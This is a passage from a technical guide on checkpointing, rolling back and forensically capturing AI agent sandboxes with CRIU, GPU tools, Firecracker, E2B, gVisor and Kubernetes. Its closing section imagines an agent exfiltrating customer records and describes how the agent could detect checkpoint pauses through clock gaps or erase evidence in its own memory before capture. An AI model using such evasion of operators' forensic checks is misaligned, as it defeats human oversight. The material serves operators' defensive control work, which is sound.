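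$$1200 \le \text{first byte} < 1200 + W \quad \text{or} \quad 1200 \le \text{last byte} < 1200 + W$$

If the new request is also 200 bytes long, its last byte is 1199 and it fails both tests. The peer discards it without passing any of it to the payment company's program, and replies that it next expects byte 1200. The agent's kernel has just sent bytes 1000 to 1199, so it accepts this reply as their acknowledgment, deletes them from its send queue, and treats the new request as delivered.

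Requests of other lengths fail differently. If the new request is 150 bytes long, the peer again discards the packet and replies that it expects byte 1200. But the agent's end has sent nothing past byte 1149, and under the standard it can't accept an acknowledgment for bytes it hasn't sent. The agent's end keeps resending the request until it reaches the retransmission limit, unless the agent's program sends more data first. If the request is 260 bytes long, the last 60 are new to the peer. It discards the first 200 and passes on the rest, so the payment company's program receives the end of the new request right after the whole old one. The program could mistake those 60 bytes for the start of another request if the connection is unencrypted. TLS would detect the error and end the connection.

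Transfer in the other direction also fails, because the agent's end is waiting for bytes 5000 to 5299, which the peer no longer has. Suppose the peer sends another 100 bytes, numbered 5300 to 5399. If the agent's end has already resent its 200 bytes, it sets the new data aside because of the gap before it, and replies with acknowledgment number 5000, meaning that byte 5000 is the next one it needs. (If it hasn't sent them yet, it discards the peer's packet, which acknowledges bytes it hasn't sent.) The peer received acknowledgment number 5300 earlier, so it ignores this reply as an old duplicate. It resends bytes 5300 to 5399 until it reaches its own retransmission limit, then closes the connection. If the peer has nothing to send, the agent's program waits for a reply until its own timeout, if it has one.

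The two ends can get stuck exchanging acknowledgments even before the agent sends anything. The TCP standard requires each end to answer an unacceptable packet with an acknowledgment, which the other end then rejects too. The Linux kernel documentation calls this an "ack loop". By default, Linux slows the loop by leaving at least half a second between these replies.

Timestamps, which Linux enables by default, cause another problem after a rollback. When both ends use them, a receiver discards any packet with an older timestamp than it has already seen, since the packet is probably a delayed duplicate. CRIU restarts the timestamp clock from its saved value. This works after a pause, but after a rollback it makes the agent's new packets look old. If the agent sent its last packet before the rollback ten minutes after the checkpoint, the peer would discard everything the restored agent sent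 for about the first ten minutes.

A rollback also resets the TLS counters in the process's memory. The TLS library then encrypts the new request with the same key and counter value it used for an earlier one. With AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, someone who recorded both packets could learn something about their contents. So even if the TCP sequence numbers could be corrected by hand, continuing an encrypted session after a rollback would be a mistake.

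A saved connection is therefore usable only until the two ends exchange more data. This is one reason why CRIU's manual warns against `--leave-running`.

### Closing and reconnecting

The simplest solution is to give up the old connection. With `--tcp-close`, CRIU neither saves established connections nor blocks their packets during the dump, and it restores their sockets as closed. The program gets an error when it next uses one of these sockets and can then open a new connection, with new sequence numbers and encryption keys. The address no longer has to stay the same.

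This option suits regular checkpoints of a working agent. When combined with `--leave-running`, the agent should keep its connections through the freeze, while any copy restored later starts without them.

The program must be able to handle the error. Many web client libraries automatically open a new connection when an idle one has closed, but repeating a request that was already under way is riskier. If the checkpoint was taken after the payment company received the request to create a discount code but before its answer arrived, the restored program can't tell whether the code exists, and sending the request again may create a second one.

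A model reply is easier to replace. Suppose the harness runs inside the sandbox and has received half a reply at the checkpoint. After a restore with `--tcp-close`, the harness still has that half in memory, but the rest will never arrive. It should discard the partial reply and resend the whole conversation, which Codex does on every request anyway. The user pays for some tokens twice, and the new reply may differ from the first. If the harness had already started running a tool call from the partial reply, it also has to handle the results of that call.

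If a process is paused while receiving a model's reply, TCP repair can save the reply as long as the pause is short. The part that has already arrived is in the process's memory or the receive queue, and the model provider's server resends any packets dropped while the connection was blocked, so the reply finishes late. A rollback would lose the part of the reply that arrived after the checkpoint. The server can't resend that part, so the harness would wait until it timed out.

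A checkpoint usually delays the agent least while the harness is waiting for the model. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, a reply may be arriving at that moment over a connection that is part of the checkpoint. Running the harness outside the sandbox keeps that connection out of the checkpoint, so the operator can freeze the sandbox without affecting the reply.

### Keeping the connection in a proxy

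The other remedy is to use a proxy, a separate program outside the recovery boundary that holds the connection to the remote service. The sandbox connects only to the proxy. After a restore, the sandbox opens a new local connection to the proxy, while the remote connection stays open and keeps its address. DeltaBox, a rollback system for agents, uses a network proxy.

A proxy that only passes bytes along solves only part of the rollback problem. After a rollback, the remote service still has the old request, and the restored program's new bytes follow it in the same stream. If the program does its own encryption, its counters also no longer match the service's. To handle a rollback, the proxy has to do the encryption itself and track where each request and reply begins and ends. The proxy can then also read everything the agent sends, and the keys for the outside connection stay out of the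 sandbox's checkpoints.

With such a proxy, a model reply can keep arriving while the sandbox is frozen or being restored. The proxy stores the reply and can return it at no extra cost when the restored harness sends the same request again. This is what the operator wants after a crash, but after a deliberate rollback the same reply could lead the agent to repeat the action the operator wanted to undo. The proxy therefore needs a record of why the sandbox was restored, or an instruction from the operator to discard the stored reply.

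The proxy can't take back a request it has already passed on, such as the one for the first discount code. To avoid this, it would have to hold each request until the operator no longer expects to roll back past it, which would delay every reply the agent is waiting for.

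## Programs that hold state on a GPU

A graphics processor (GPU) has its own memory and usually connects to the rest of the machine through a link called PCIe. An ordinary CRIU dump can't save the part of a program's state that is in GPU memory. The shop agent isn't affected, because its harness calls a remote model and its test server runs on the main processor. But an agent that trains a small model in its sandbox does hold GPU state, and so does the server that runs the agent's language model.

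### What an ordinary dump misses

CRIU reads a process's memory pages and the Linux kernel's records about the process. Neither includes the GPU's memory, which may hold model weights and half-finished results, or the registers of the thousands of threads running on the GPU. The driver, the vendor's software that controls the GPU, keeps further records, such as the queues of submitted work and the addresses of the program's GPU data. If CRIU restored only the ordinary memory, the program would resume with GPU addresses that are no longer valid.

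Earlier tools got around this by placing a library between the program and the driver. The library logged every call to the GPU, and the tool replayed them to restore the program. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks. Logging slows down every call, even when nobody is making a checkpoint. Programs built with PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, may need recompiling before the library can intercept their calls. And because some GPU computations give slightly different results each time they run, the replay may not reproduce the original state.

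CRIU now uses plugins instead. When CRIU finds an object it doesn't support, it tries each plugin until one can handle it, according to CRIU's *Plugins*. The plugin saves the object under an identifier, which CRIU passes back to it during the restore. For GPUs, the plugin uses the driver to get the state out of the device. AMD and NVIDIA have both added checkpoint functions to their drivers, and CRIU has included plugins for both since version 4.0.

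### cuda-checkpoint, step by step

NVIDIA's tool is called cuda-checkpoint, after CUDA, the company's software for running programs on its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU*, it suspends a program's use of the GPU in four steps:

1. The driver locks all calls that would start work, manage resources or otherwise change the GPU's state. A thread that makes such a call has to wait.
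2. Work that the program has already submitted runs to completion, so there are no half-finished functions to save.
3. The driver copies the GPU's memory into host memory, the machine's ordinary memory, as part of the process.
4. The driver releases the GPU. The process no longer refers to any GPU hardware, and CRIU can dump it like any other.

To restore the program, CRIU rebuilds the process with the GPU data still in host memory. The driver then acquires a GPU, copies the data back to its original addresses, recreates the work queues and other objects, and removes the lock.

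NVIDIA demonstrates this with a program that keeps a counter in GPU memory and adds one whenever it receives a packet. The counter starts at 100, and the program answers the first packet with 101. The process is then dumped, killed and restored, and it answers the next packet with 102. Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* describes a variation in which engineers changed the copy of the counter in host memory before the restore, and the program continued counting from the new value. An operator can therefore inspect or edit GPU data while it is in host memory, though finding a particular value in a large program would be much harder.

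On its own, cuda-checkpoint leaves the program's ordinary threads running. This can cause problems with programs such as Ollama, which runs language models locally and has threads that restart unresponsive GPU tasks. CRIU therefore stops the ordinary threads too, but only after the GPU lock is in place, because cuda-checkpoint can't lock a frozen process. This rules out the control group freezer, so the plugin makes CRIU use ptrace alone. If the submitted work hasn't finished after ten seconds, CRIU abandons the checkpoint and tries to restore the original state.

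AMD's method differs in two of these steps. The driver interrupts running GPU functions and saves their state instead of waiting for them to finish, and the plugin writes the GPU data directly to the checkpoint files.

### How long the copy takes

Suppose a program fills all 80 GB of a large GPU's memory, and the link to host memory carries 25 GB per second. The copy takes

$$\frac{80 \text{ GB}}{25 \text{ GB/s}} = 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

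before anything reaches the disk. The host also needs 80 GB of free memory to receive it. If the operator only wants to lend the GPU to another job, the data can stay there, and copying it back takes another 3.2 seconds. For a checkpoint that survives a power cut, CRIU has to write the data to storage too. At the 1 GB per second assumed for CRIU earlier, this adds 80 seconds, and the program stays stopped throughout.

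The measured copies were much slower than 25 GB per second. Stoyanov and colleagues checkpointed programs that were training language models on NVIDIA H100 and A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, in servers with hard disks. They ran each experiment ten times and report these averages for a single GPU:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, A100 | GPT-2 XL, H100 | GPT-2 XL, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
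| GPU memory in use | 54 GB | 54 GB | 58 GB | 58 GB |
| Whole checkpoint | 77.4 s | 146.4 s | 88.8 s | 130.8 s |
| Of which writing memory to storage | 47.2 s | 117.6 s | 54.8 s | 99.8 s |
| Whole restore | 38.8 s | 98.9 s | 43.4 s | 145.1 s |

The H100 server also had more processor cores and memory, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the GPU. For GPT-2 XL, moving the data from the GPU to host memory took about 28 seconds, at roughly 2 GB per second, and moving it back took 11 seconds. At 2 GB per second, moving the 80 GB in the example to host memory would take about 39 seconds.

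CRIU's reported frozen time understates how long a GPU program is interrupted. For Llama on the H100, CRIU reports 50.5 seconds frozen and another 26.9 seconds "freezing". The freezing period appears to include copying data out of the GPU, during which the program can't use the GPU either, so the interruption lasted close to the full 77 seconds.

Stoyanov and colleagues compared CRIUgpu with Cricket, an open-source system that logs and replays GPU calls, but only on how much Cricket slows a program in normal operation. Cricket's logging added a delay that grew as training went on, while CRIUgpu adds none between checkpoints. The researchers didn't measure Cricket's checkpoint and restore times, so no direct comparison supports their claim of much faster recovery.

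### PhoenixOS: copying while the GPU works

CRIU's pre-dumps depend on the processor and kernel detecting which pages change, and GPUs don't offer an equivalent. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the SOSP conference in 2025) gets the same information from the program's calls to the GPU.

When a program starts a GPU function, it passes the addresses of the data the function will use. PhoenixOS intercepts the call and predicts from these addresses which blocks of memory the function will change. If a block isn't in the checkpoint yet, PhoenixOS copies its old contents before the function can overwrite them, which is copy-on-write done in software. A function could also write to addresses that aren't in its arguments, so PhoenixOS adds checks to custom functions to detect wrong predictions. In tests on five further collections of GPU software, the prediction failed for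 one of 804 functions, because that function accessed its data through a global variable.

Wei and colleagues used servers with eight 80 GB NVIDIA A800 GPUs and kept the checkpoints in host memory. A checkpoint delayed training of Llama 2 13B by 185 milliseconds. The baseline, their own implementation of Microsoft's Singularity system, stopped the GPU for the whole copy, which took 3.2 seconds for 72 GB. One training step took 6.9 seconds, so each checkpoint with the baseline delayed training by almost half a step.

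A copy-on-write checkpoint captures a program's state at the moment copying began. Moving the program to another machine requires its latest state, so PhoenixOS uses the same approach as a CRIU pre-dump. For a server running Llama 2 70B, the final copy, made with the program stopped, took 2.1 seconds, compared with 9.7 seconds for Singularity's full copy. The final copy still covered 27 GB per GPU.

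PhoenixOS prepares GPU contexts (the driver's records for a program) before a restore, because creating one can take longer than loading the data. It starts the program while the rest of the memory is still loading. A Llama 2 13B server started from a checkpoint in host memory and handled a request within 622 milliseconds. Restoring the same model with Singularity stalled it for 6.2 seconds. PhoenixOS's added checks slowed programs by 1 to 12 per cent, and using the prepared contexts slowed normal running by up to 9 per cent.

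Results from a newer system give reason for caution about these gains. In *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that their system, GCR, cuts checkpoint latency by 72.1 per cent compared with cuda-checkpoint and 63.6 per cent compared with PhoenixOS, and restore latency by 54.2 and 87.1 per cent respectively. If the averages are comparable, PhoenixOS took about three quarters as long as cuda-checkpoint to make a checkpoint, and about three and a half times as long to restore one. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found PhoenixOS far faster than cuda-checkpoint at both. Part of the difference may come from what each group timed, since PhoenixOS is designed to shorten the program's wait and lets the copying continue in the background.

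GCR slows normal running by less than 1 per cent. It can also save only what has changed since the previous checkpoint, which made checkpoints 86.6 per cent smaller. This would help an operator who wants many rollback points for a long training run.

### Several GPUs, shared memory and fast networks

Using several GPUs makes a checkpoint larger and harder to keep consistent. When Stoyanov and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on one, two and four A100s, the checkpoint grew from 10 to 20 to 41 GB, because each GPU held its own copy of the model. Checkpointing time rose almost in proportion, from 12.8 to 26.5 to 55.1 seconds. The GPUs also exchange data, so a checkpoint must not record one GPU as having received data that another has yet to send. PhoenixOS can checkpoint jobs on several GPUs, but relies on a hint from the user to stop them all at a safe point.

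NVIDIA's first version of cuda-checkpoint, released with driver 550 in 2024, couldn't handle memory shared between the CPU and the GPU or between processes. It also couldn't move a program to another GPU. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the driver can now restore a program onto a different GPU if the new one has the same type of chip and enough memory. The operator's software can also copy the GPU data directly to storage it chooses, without the driver first placing it all in host memory.

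Support for checkpointing working model servers is still limited. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* covers Dynamo, the company's system for running such servers, and lists single-GPU checkpoints as supported with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Checkpoints across several GPUs in one machine are "highly experimental" with vLLM and unfinished with SGLang. Checkpoints across several machines are unfinished with both. The largest models need several GPUs, so NVIDIA mostly doesn't support checkpointing their servers.

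Fast networks make checkpointing harder. With RDMA, a network card reads and writes another machine's memory directly, using permissions that the program registered with the card. These registrations are held in the hardware, and the program has to create them again after a restore. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply confirms that checkpoints also don't work when confidential computing protects a program's memory from the machine's owner. If they did, the owner could use a checkpoint to move the data to a machine of their choosing.

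### Model servers and the attention cache

A model server usually handles many conversations at once, and its GPU produces tokens for them in shared batches. Freezing the server to stop one agent would also interrupt every other conversation. Wei and colleagues estimate that a stall of just over two seconds disrupts thousands of tokens. A rollback would be worse, because the server would lose recent work for every user, and replies in progress would fail because of the TCP problems described earlier. To pause or roll back a single agent, the operator should act on its harness and sandbox and leave the model server running.

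The server's main state for each conversation is the attention cache, also called the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again when producing later tokens. The prompt cache described earlier consists of these saved numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 8 sets of 128 keys and 128 values each, at two bytes per number, one token takes up

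$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

A conversation of 50,000 tokens therefore needs about 6.6 GB of cache, while its text is perhaps 200 KB. The cache depends only on the model and the text, so the server can discard it and rebuild it when the harness next sends the conversation. To roll back to turn three, the harness sends the conversation only up to that turn.

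The next reply may still differ from the original because the model samples it. Even with the random choices fixed, a GPU may add numbers in a different order when other conversations share the batch, which changes the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the agent may then take a different action.

Checkpoints of model servers are more useful for starting new servers quickly. *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot* describes a server that loads its model and then writes a file to signal that it is ready. The server is checkpointed while it waits in a loop, before it connects to the rest of the system. The restored copy finds a second file, leaves the loop and opens its own connections. Because the server has no conversations yet, it can release its cache memory before the checkpoint. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B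 on a B200 GPU, this reduced the checkpoint from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB.

Even then, standard CRIU took 119 seconds to restore a 129 GiB checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss-120b, because it read the data one piece at a time. For larger models, restoring a checkpoint could take longer than starting normally. NVIDIA's engineers cut the 119 seconds to 15 by changing CRIU to read many pieces in parallel, but they had not yet merged the changes into the standard version.

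### Devices that have moved

GPU checkpoints work because the driver can read the device's state and write it back later. CRIU has no such method for most other devices. A plugin can help where the state is a setting, as in an example by CRIU's developers that saves and restores a timer on the machine's hardware clock. The plugin can set the timer again, but the clock keeps running between the checkpoint and the restore.

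A motor's relevant state is its physical position, which a rollback doesn't restore. Suppose an operator checkpoints an agent while the robot arm it controls is at 10 degrees. The agent then turns the arm to 40 degrees, and the operator rolls back. The program's memory again contains 10 degrees, but the arm is still at 40. If the agent now sends the command "turn by 20 degrees", the arm goes to 60 instead of 30. The command "go to 30 degrees" would reach the right position, but the arm would approach it from the other side and might hit something. A restored program therefore has to read the arm's position from a sensor before it sends any command. It can then move the arm back to 10 degrees, but this new movement won't undo other effects of the first one, such as knocking over a glass.

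Even pausing a control program can be dangerous while the device it controls is moving, because the motor may keep following its last command. If a robot arm moves at 10 centimeters per second and its program is frozen for 3.2 seconds, as in the GPU example, the arm travels 32 centimeters with nothing controlling it. The operator has to stop the motor first or use a motor controller that stops it when commands no longer arrive.

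## Snapshots of the whole sandbox: Firecracker, E2B and gVisor

An operator can avoid many of CRIU's limits by running the sandbox in a virtual machine and saving the whole machine, including its kernel, but the resulting checkpoint is larger.

E2B runs its sandboxes on Firecracker, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) program that runs microVMs. MicroVMs are small virtual machines with few emulated devices, built to start quickly. Firecracker's developers call a checkpoint of a microVM a snapshot.

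### Taking and loading a snapshot

Firecracker's documentation describes how to take a snapshot:

1. The operator pauses the microVM. Its virtual processors stop, and with them every process inside and the microVM's own kernel.
2. Firecracker writes two files. One holds the processor registers and the state of emulated devices such as the network card. The other holds the memory.
3. The operator copies the virtual disk, which Firecracker doesn't save.
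4. The operator resumes the microVM or shuts it down.

The disk has to be copied before the microVM resumes. Otherwise the shop's test server could write to the disk first, and the saved memory and files would no longer match. The disk copy is also incomplete without the saved memory, because a kernel often holds recent file changes in memory before writing them to disk. After a full restore, the microVM's kernel still has those changes and writes them later.

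To restore the microVM, the operator starts a new Firecracker process, makes the copied disk available under its old path and loads the two files. The microVM then continues from its next instruction.

E2B carries out these steps for its users, but taking a snapshot briefly pauses the original sandbox. E2B warns that this pause drops all active connections, including those that carry the output of running commands. A harness outside the sandbox therefore has to reconnect after every snapshot, even one that nobody restores.

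### Saving only what has changed

A full snapshot contains all of the microVM's memory, whether or not a program is using it. At the 1 GB per second assumed earlier, a 2 GB microVM takes 2 seconds to save, although a coding agent inside it might need only 185 MB between commands.

Firecracker can also make incremental snapshots, which contain only the memory pages that changed since the previous snapshot. The operator has to turn on page tracking beforehand, which uses some processor time. An incremental snapshot can't start a microVM by itself. The operator first has to copy the pages from each incremental snapshot, oldest first, into the memory file of the last full snapshot. The device state comes only from the newest snapshot.

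This merge overwrites the full snapshot's memory file, so an operator who merges the changes up to turn four needs another copy of the original file to return to turn three. Firecracker's developers declared snapshots ready for general use in version 1.13, but kept incremental snapshots as a preview feature.

### Starting before the memory has loaded

The host's kernel reads each page of the memory file when the microVM first accesses it, so Firecracker can resume a microVM without reading the whole file first. The memory is copy-on-write, so several microVMs can start from the same file and share the pages that none of them has changed. The developers' early target was to resume a 512 MB microVM on an Intel machine in under 8 milliseconds.

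The memory file has to stay in place, unchanged, for as long as any of these microVMs runs, because a microVM may still need a page from it days after being restored. Modifying the file corrupts the microVM's memory. CRIU's lazy restore, by contrast, needs the saved copy only until the last page has arrived.

The 8 milliseconds also exclude later waits for memory pages to load. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, suggests predicting which pages a microVM will need by observing other copies of the same snapshot. *FaaSnap*, a research system built on Firecracker, loads the expected pages in advance. Functions run this way were on average only 3.5 per cent slower than functions started from snapshots already in memory.

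E2B reports that prefetching is much less effective for snapshots of running sandboxes, such as checkpoints of an agent mid-task, than for templates, the prepared images from which new sandboxes start. E2B restarts the operating system before capturing a template, so the template's memory is compact. A working sandbox's memory is more fragmented, and an operator may restore a rollback point only once, leaving no earlier restores on which to base predictions.

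### gVisor: a kernel that saves its own records

gVisor, developed by Google, runs containers on a kernel that is itself an ordinary program on the host. When a process in the sandbox opens a file or starts a child, gVisor handles the request and records the result in its own memory. To make a checkpoint, it writes out these records and the application's memory, without saving a complete virtual machine.

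According to gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore* page, when restoring a checkpoint, gVisor loads the kernel records first and then starts the application. It loads the rest of the memory in the background, moving on to any missing page the application needs next. Background loading requires an uncompressed checkpoint, and the operator has to keep the files until it finishes. gVisor also leaves pages that contain only zeros out of checkpoints, which makes them smaller, but searching for those pages can make checkpointing take longer.

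By default, gVisor stops the container after a checkpoint. An option keeps it running, but gVisor does this by immediately restoring the container, which may then have a different process ID on the host.

Programs in the sandbox can also detect a restore. When a program reads the file `/proc/gvisor/checkpoint`, the read waits until the next checkpoint is complete, then returns "resume" in the original sandbox or "restore" in a restored copy. With the operator's permission, a program can start a checkpoint by writing to the same file. A test server could start one after loading its data, then open new connections only in the restored copies.

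### How long E2B and CubeSandbox take

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured several of these methods on one 96-core server with a fast solid-state disk. They replayed recorded searches in which an agent tried to repair software. The agent explored a tree of possible fixes, often returning to an earlier state to try another one. Each search averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. The researchers ran E2B's software on their own machine, along with CubeSandbox, another system that runs sandboxes in virtual machines. These are the average times in milliseconds:

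| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 | 424.7 |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| Firecracker with incremental snapshots | 647.9 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with copies of the files | 567.6 | 609.5 |

All four methods saved memory incrementally. The plain Firecracker setup was slow to restore because it had to copy the original memory file and merge the later changes into it for each rollback.

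CubeSandbox spent 84 per cent of each checkpoint, about 705 milliseconds, creating the memory snapshot. Copying files took little time in either system. When E2B restored a sandbox, 61 per cent of the time was spent waiting for the agent's first response after the virtual machine had resumed. That wait and restarting the connection to E2B's helper program inside the sandbox together took 85 per cent. Part of the wait may be time spent loading memory pages on demand, but Dong and colleagues don't report that separately.

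At these averages, one search spends about 40 seconds on checkpoints and restores with either E2B or CubeSandbox. In replays of 12 complete searches, checkpointing and restoring took up 41.5 per cent of the running time with E2B and 46.3 per cent with CubeSandbox. These delays would hardly affect an agent that its operator rolls back once an hour.

E2B's own figures are higher. Its *Sandbox persistence* page lists about 4 seconds per GiB of memory for a pause and about 1 second for a resume, so a 2 GiB sandbox would take about 8 seconds to pause. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because E2B's describe its hosted service and grow with memory size, while Dong and colleagues made incremental snapshots on a local disk. Dong and colleagues had also built DeltaBox, a competing system that rolls back in milliseconds, so an independent test would be more convincing.

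Frequent pauses can fail too. E2B is introducing a rule that a sandbox can't be paused until its previous snapshot is finished. If E2B refuses a pause, the sandbox keeps running. If the sandbox was due to pause automatically, E2B keeps trying for up to about two minutes. If it still can't save the memory, it saves only the files, and the test server is no longer running when the sandbox resumes.

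### Whole sandbox or selected processes

A microVM snapshot can save many things that CRIU refuses to dump. If the shop agent is stepping through the test server in a debugger, or the server holds a file lock, the debugging session and the lock survive because their records are in the microVM's own kernel. Two programs connected by a local socket are restored together. Process start times and resource counters, which can change in a CRIU restore, stay the same.

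However, the operator can't choose which processes to roll back. If two agents share a microVM and one needs a rollback, the other loses its work too. E2B and CubeSandbox avoid this by giving each line of work its own virtual machine, but this uses more memory, and each machine has to resume after every restore.

In the DeltaBox tests, CRIU's checkpoints took about half as long as E2B's. With CRIU, the agent waited only 91 milliseconds on average, because most of the dump happened while the model was replying. A microVM snapshot paused the agent for the whole snapshot, because the agent ran inside the microVM. If the harness ran outside the microVM, an operator could probably overlap much of a one-second snapshot with a model reply too.

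### Restoring one snapshot twice

Operators often start many copies from one snapshot to avoid repeating slow initialization. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) cites a finding that initialization takes 25 to 95 per cent of cloud functions' start-up time. An agent might try a different repair in each copy.

The copies start with identical memory, including data that should be unique. A random number generator computes its output from a secret internal state, so two copies with the same state produce the same "random" numbers. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, this continues until the kernel mixes in new unpredictable data. If both copies of the shop's test server create a login token, the tokens may be identical. *#snapsafety*, a talk description from the open-source conference FOSDEM, adds that two copies on one network can have the same network configuration.

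Repeated random numbers can also expose private keys. ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures, needs a new secret number $k$ for each message. A signature consists of a number $r$, computed from $k$, and

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

where $z$ comes from the message, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. If two copies sign different messages with the same $k$, anyone who has both signatures can calculate

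$$k = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{s_1 - s_2} \bmod n, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - z_1}{r} \bmod n$$

and can then forge signatures. Some programs avoid this by computing $k$ from the message and the private key instead of drawing it at random.

Moving a sandbox to another machine is safe if the original never runs again, because only one copy uses the saved state. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* and Firecracker's documentation both make this exception. It doesn't cover a rollback, even if the operator kills the original first, because the original has already used random numbers since the snapshot and the restored copy may use them again.

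### Making the copies different

A virtual machine's kernel can detect a restore through a generation ID, a random number that changes with each restore. AWS's *#snapsafe* (2022) describes the sequence. The program that runs the virtual machine changes the ID, sends a notification and starts the virtual processors. The Linux driver then reads the new ID and mixes it into the kernel's random number generator. A program that requests random numbers just before the driver responds can still get repeated ones.

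The generation ID also doesn't reach random number generators inside programs. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has its own generator. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) points out that such a library has no loop in which to watch for notifications. A counter that the library can check whenever it needs a random number works better. According to a NetBSD bug report, a newer version of Linux's `getrandom` function has such a counter, which makes generators inside programs refresh their state. Firecracker 1.15 added VMClock, a virtual device that also lets software in the microVM detect a restore.

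AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to take random numbers from the kernel, and AWS supplies a modified OpenSSL that is safe to use with snapshots. The document also advises developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a copy has started. To replace any that already exist, AWS provides a hook, which is a function that runs at that point.

New random numbers don't change credentials that are already in memory. If every copy has the same access token for the payment company, the company can't tell which copy sent a request, and canceling the token cuts off all of them. The operator has to give each copy its own token. In gVisor, a restored program can read new settings from a file that the operator fills in at restore time.

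### Clocks after a restore

Programs mainly use two clocks, one for the time of day and another, called monotonic, that only moves forward and measures elapsed time. After a Firecracker restore, the time-of-day clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. If the operator restores a sandbox on Monday from a snapshot taken on Friday, programs inside still use Friday's date until something corrects the clock. They might then reject a website's new security certificate as not yet valid.

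Moving every clock forward would cause a different problem, because timeouts would expire at once. Earlier versions of Firecracker had this problem on some machines, where the monotonic clock jumped ahead by the time elapsed since the snapshot. Firecracker 1.16 fixed this and made the jump optional.

gVisor treats the two clocks differently. The time of day jumps to the host's current time, while the monotonic clock continues from its saved value. If a harness in the sandbox had 40 seconds left on a timeout at the checkpoint, it still has at least 40 seconds after the restore. A timer set for midnight on Saturday expires as soon as the sandbox resumes on Monday.

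## Stopping an agent and examining its memory

An operator who stops an agent for doing something wrong may also want to find out what it did. Suppose the shop agent starts sending customer records to an unknown address. Killing its container ends the transfer, but also destroys the memory that would show what the agent had read, which processes it had started and where the data went. Checkpointing the container before killing it preserves this evidence.

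### Copying before killing

In *CUSTOS*, Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) measured how much the order of copying and killing matters. They placed a secret in a container's memory, then triggered an automatic response that both copied the memory with CRIU and killed the container. When the copy and the kill started together, the kill destroyed the secret before it could be copied in all 1,000 trials. When the kill waited for the copy to finish, the copy contained the secret in all 1,000. In a related test, waiting delayed the kill by 0.14 seconds, and the copy took up about 10 MB.

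A program can also destroy the evidence in its own memory. In the same study, one test program overwrote its memory in about 3 milliseconds and another exited in about 7, while CRIU needed about 65 to complete a copy. These times somewhat overstate the program's advantage, because it can't erase anything once CRIU has halted it. But an agent that suspects someone is watching could erase evidence before any alert. Srinivasan and Paramadilok therefore also keep a short record of each access decision outside the container, where the program can't reach it. A harness outside the sandbox can protect an agent's conversation in the same way.

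### The request to Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines, has a feature for making such copies, called forensic container checkpointing. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a program called the kubelet manages the containers on each machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design document for the feature, describes the procedure:

1. An administrator sends a web request to the kubelet on the machine where the container is running. For the shop agent this might be `POST /checkpoint/default/shop-agent/sandbox`, where the last two parts name the pod and the container.
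2. The kubelet passes the request to the container runtime, the program that starts and stops containers. The runtime has CRIU freeze the container's processes and dump them.
3. The runtime writes an archive to the machine's disk, by default in `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints`. It contains the processes' memory and every file that differs from the container's original image.
4. The container continues running.

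If CRIU cannot complete the dump, the kubelet returns an error and the container keeps running. By default the kubelet times out after two minutes, which is enough for most sandboxes, but the 146-second checkpoint of a GPU training program described earlier would have needed a longer limit.

Kubernetes doesn't notify a container when it is checkpointed, and an attacker inside the original container can't watch anyone study the copy. But the processes stand still during the dump, so a program that checks the clock often enough can detect the gap. The design document's claim that the original container "will never know that it was checkpointed" is therefore too strong. Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, measured gaps of 0.26 seconds for a small web application and 1.27 seconds for the web server NGINX.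 A busy machine can cause similar delays, so a gap doesn't prove that the container was checkpointed.

The request makes a copy but doesn't stop the agent. If the administrator kills the container in a separate step, the agent can keep sending customer records between the two steps. One procedure that Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested prevents this by keeping the container paused until the copy is in permanent storage, then killing it.

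### Current status and limits

Kubernetes (2022) announced the feature as an early test version. The *Kubelet Checkpoint API* page now lists it as beta, on by default since version 1.30. It can't leave beta until both main container runtimes, CRI-O and containerd, support it.

Access is usually limited to administrators who can reach the kubelet on the machine itself. Customers of a managed cloud service may not have that access, and Srinivasan and Paramadilok couldn't make checkpoints this way at all on the managed cluster they tried.

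The feature copies one container at a time. If the harness and the sandbox are two containers in one pod, the sandbox keeps running while the runtime copies the harness, so the two archives may not be consistent with each other. The design document suggests freezing the whole pod first as a future addition.

The kubelet also doesn't delete old archives, so a rule that makes a checkpoint at every alert could fill the disk. Kubernetes would then mark the machine as unhealthy. A separate add-on can remove old archives.

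### Reading the archive

An examiner can move the archive to another machine and read it there without running anything in it. The usual tool is checkpointctl, which lists the processes with their command lines, environment variables, open files and network connections. It can also display the contents of memory.

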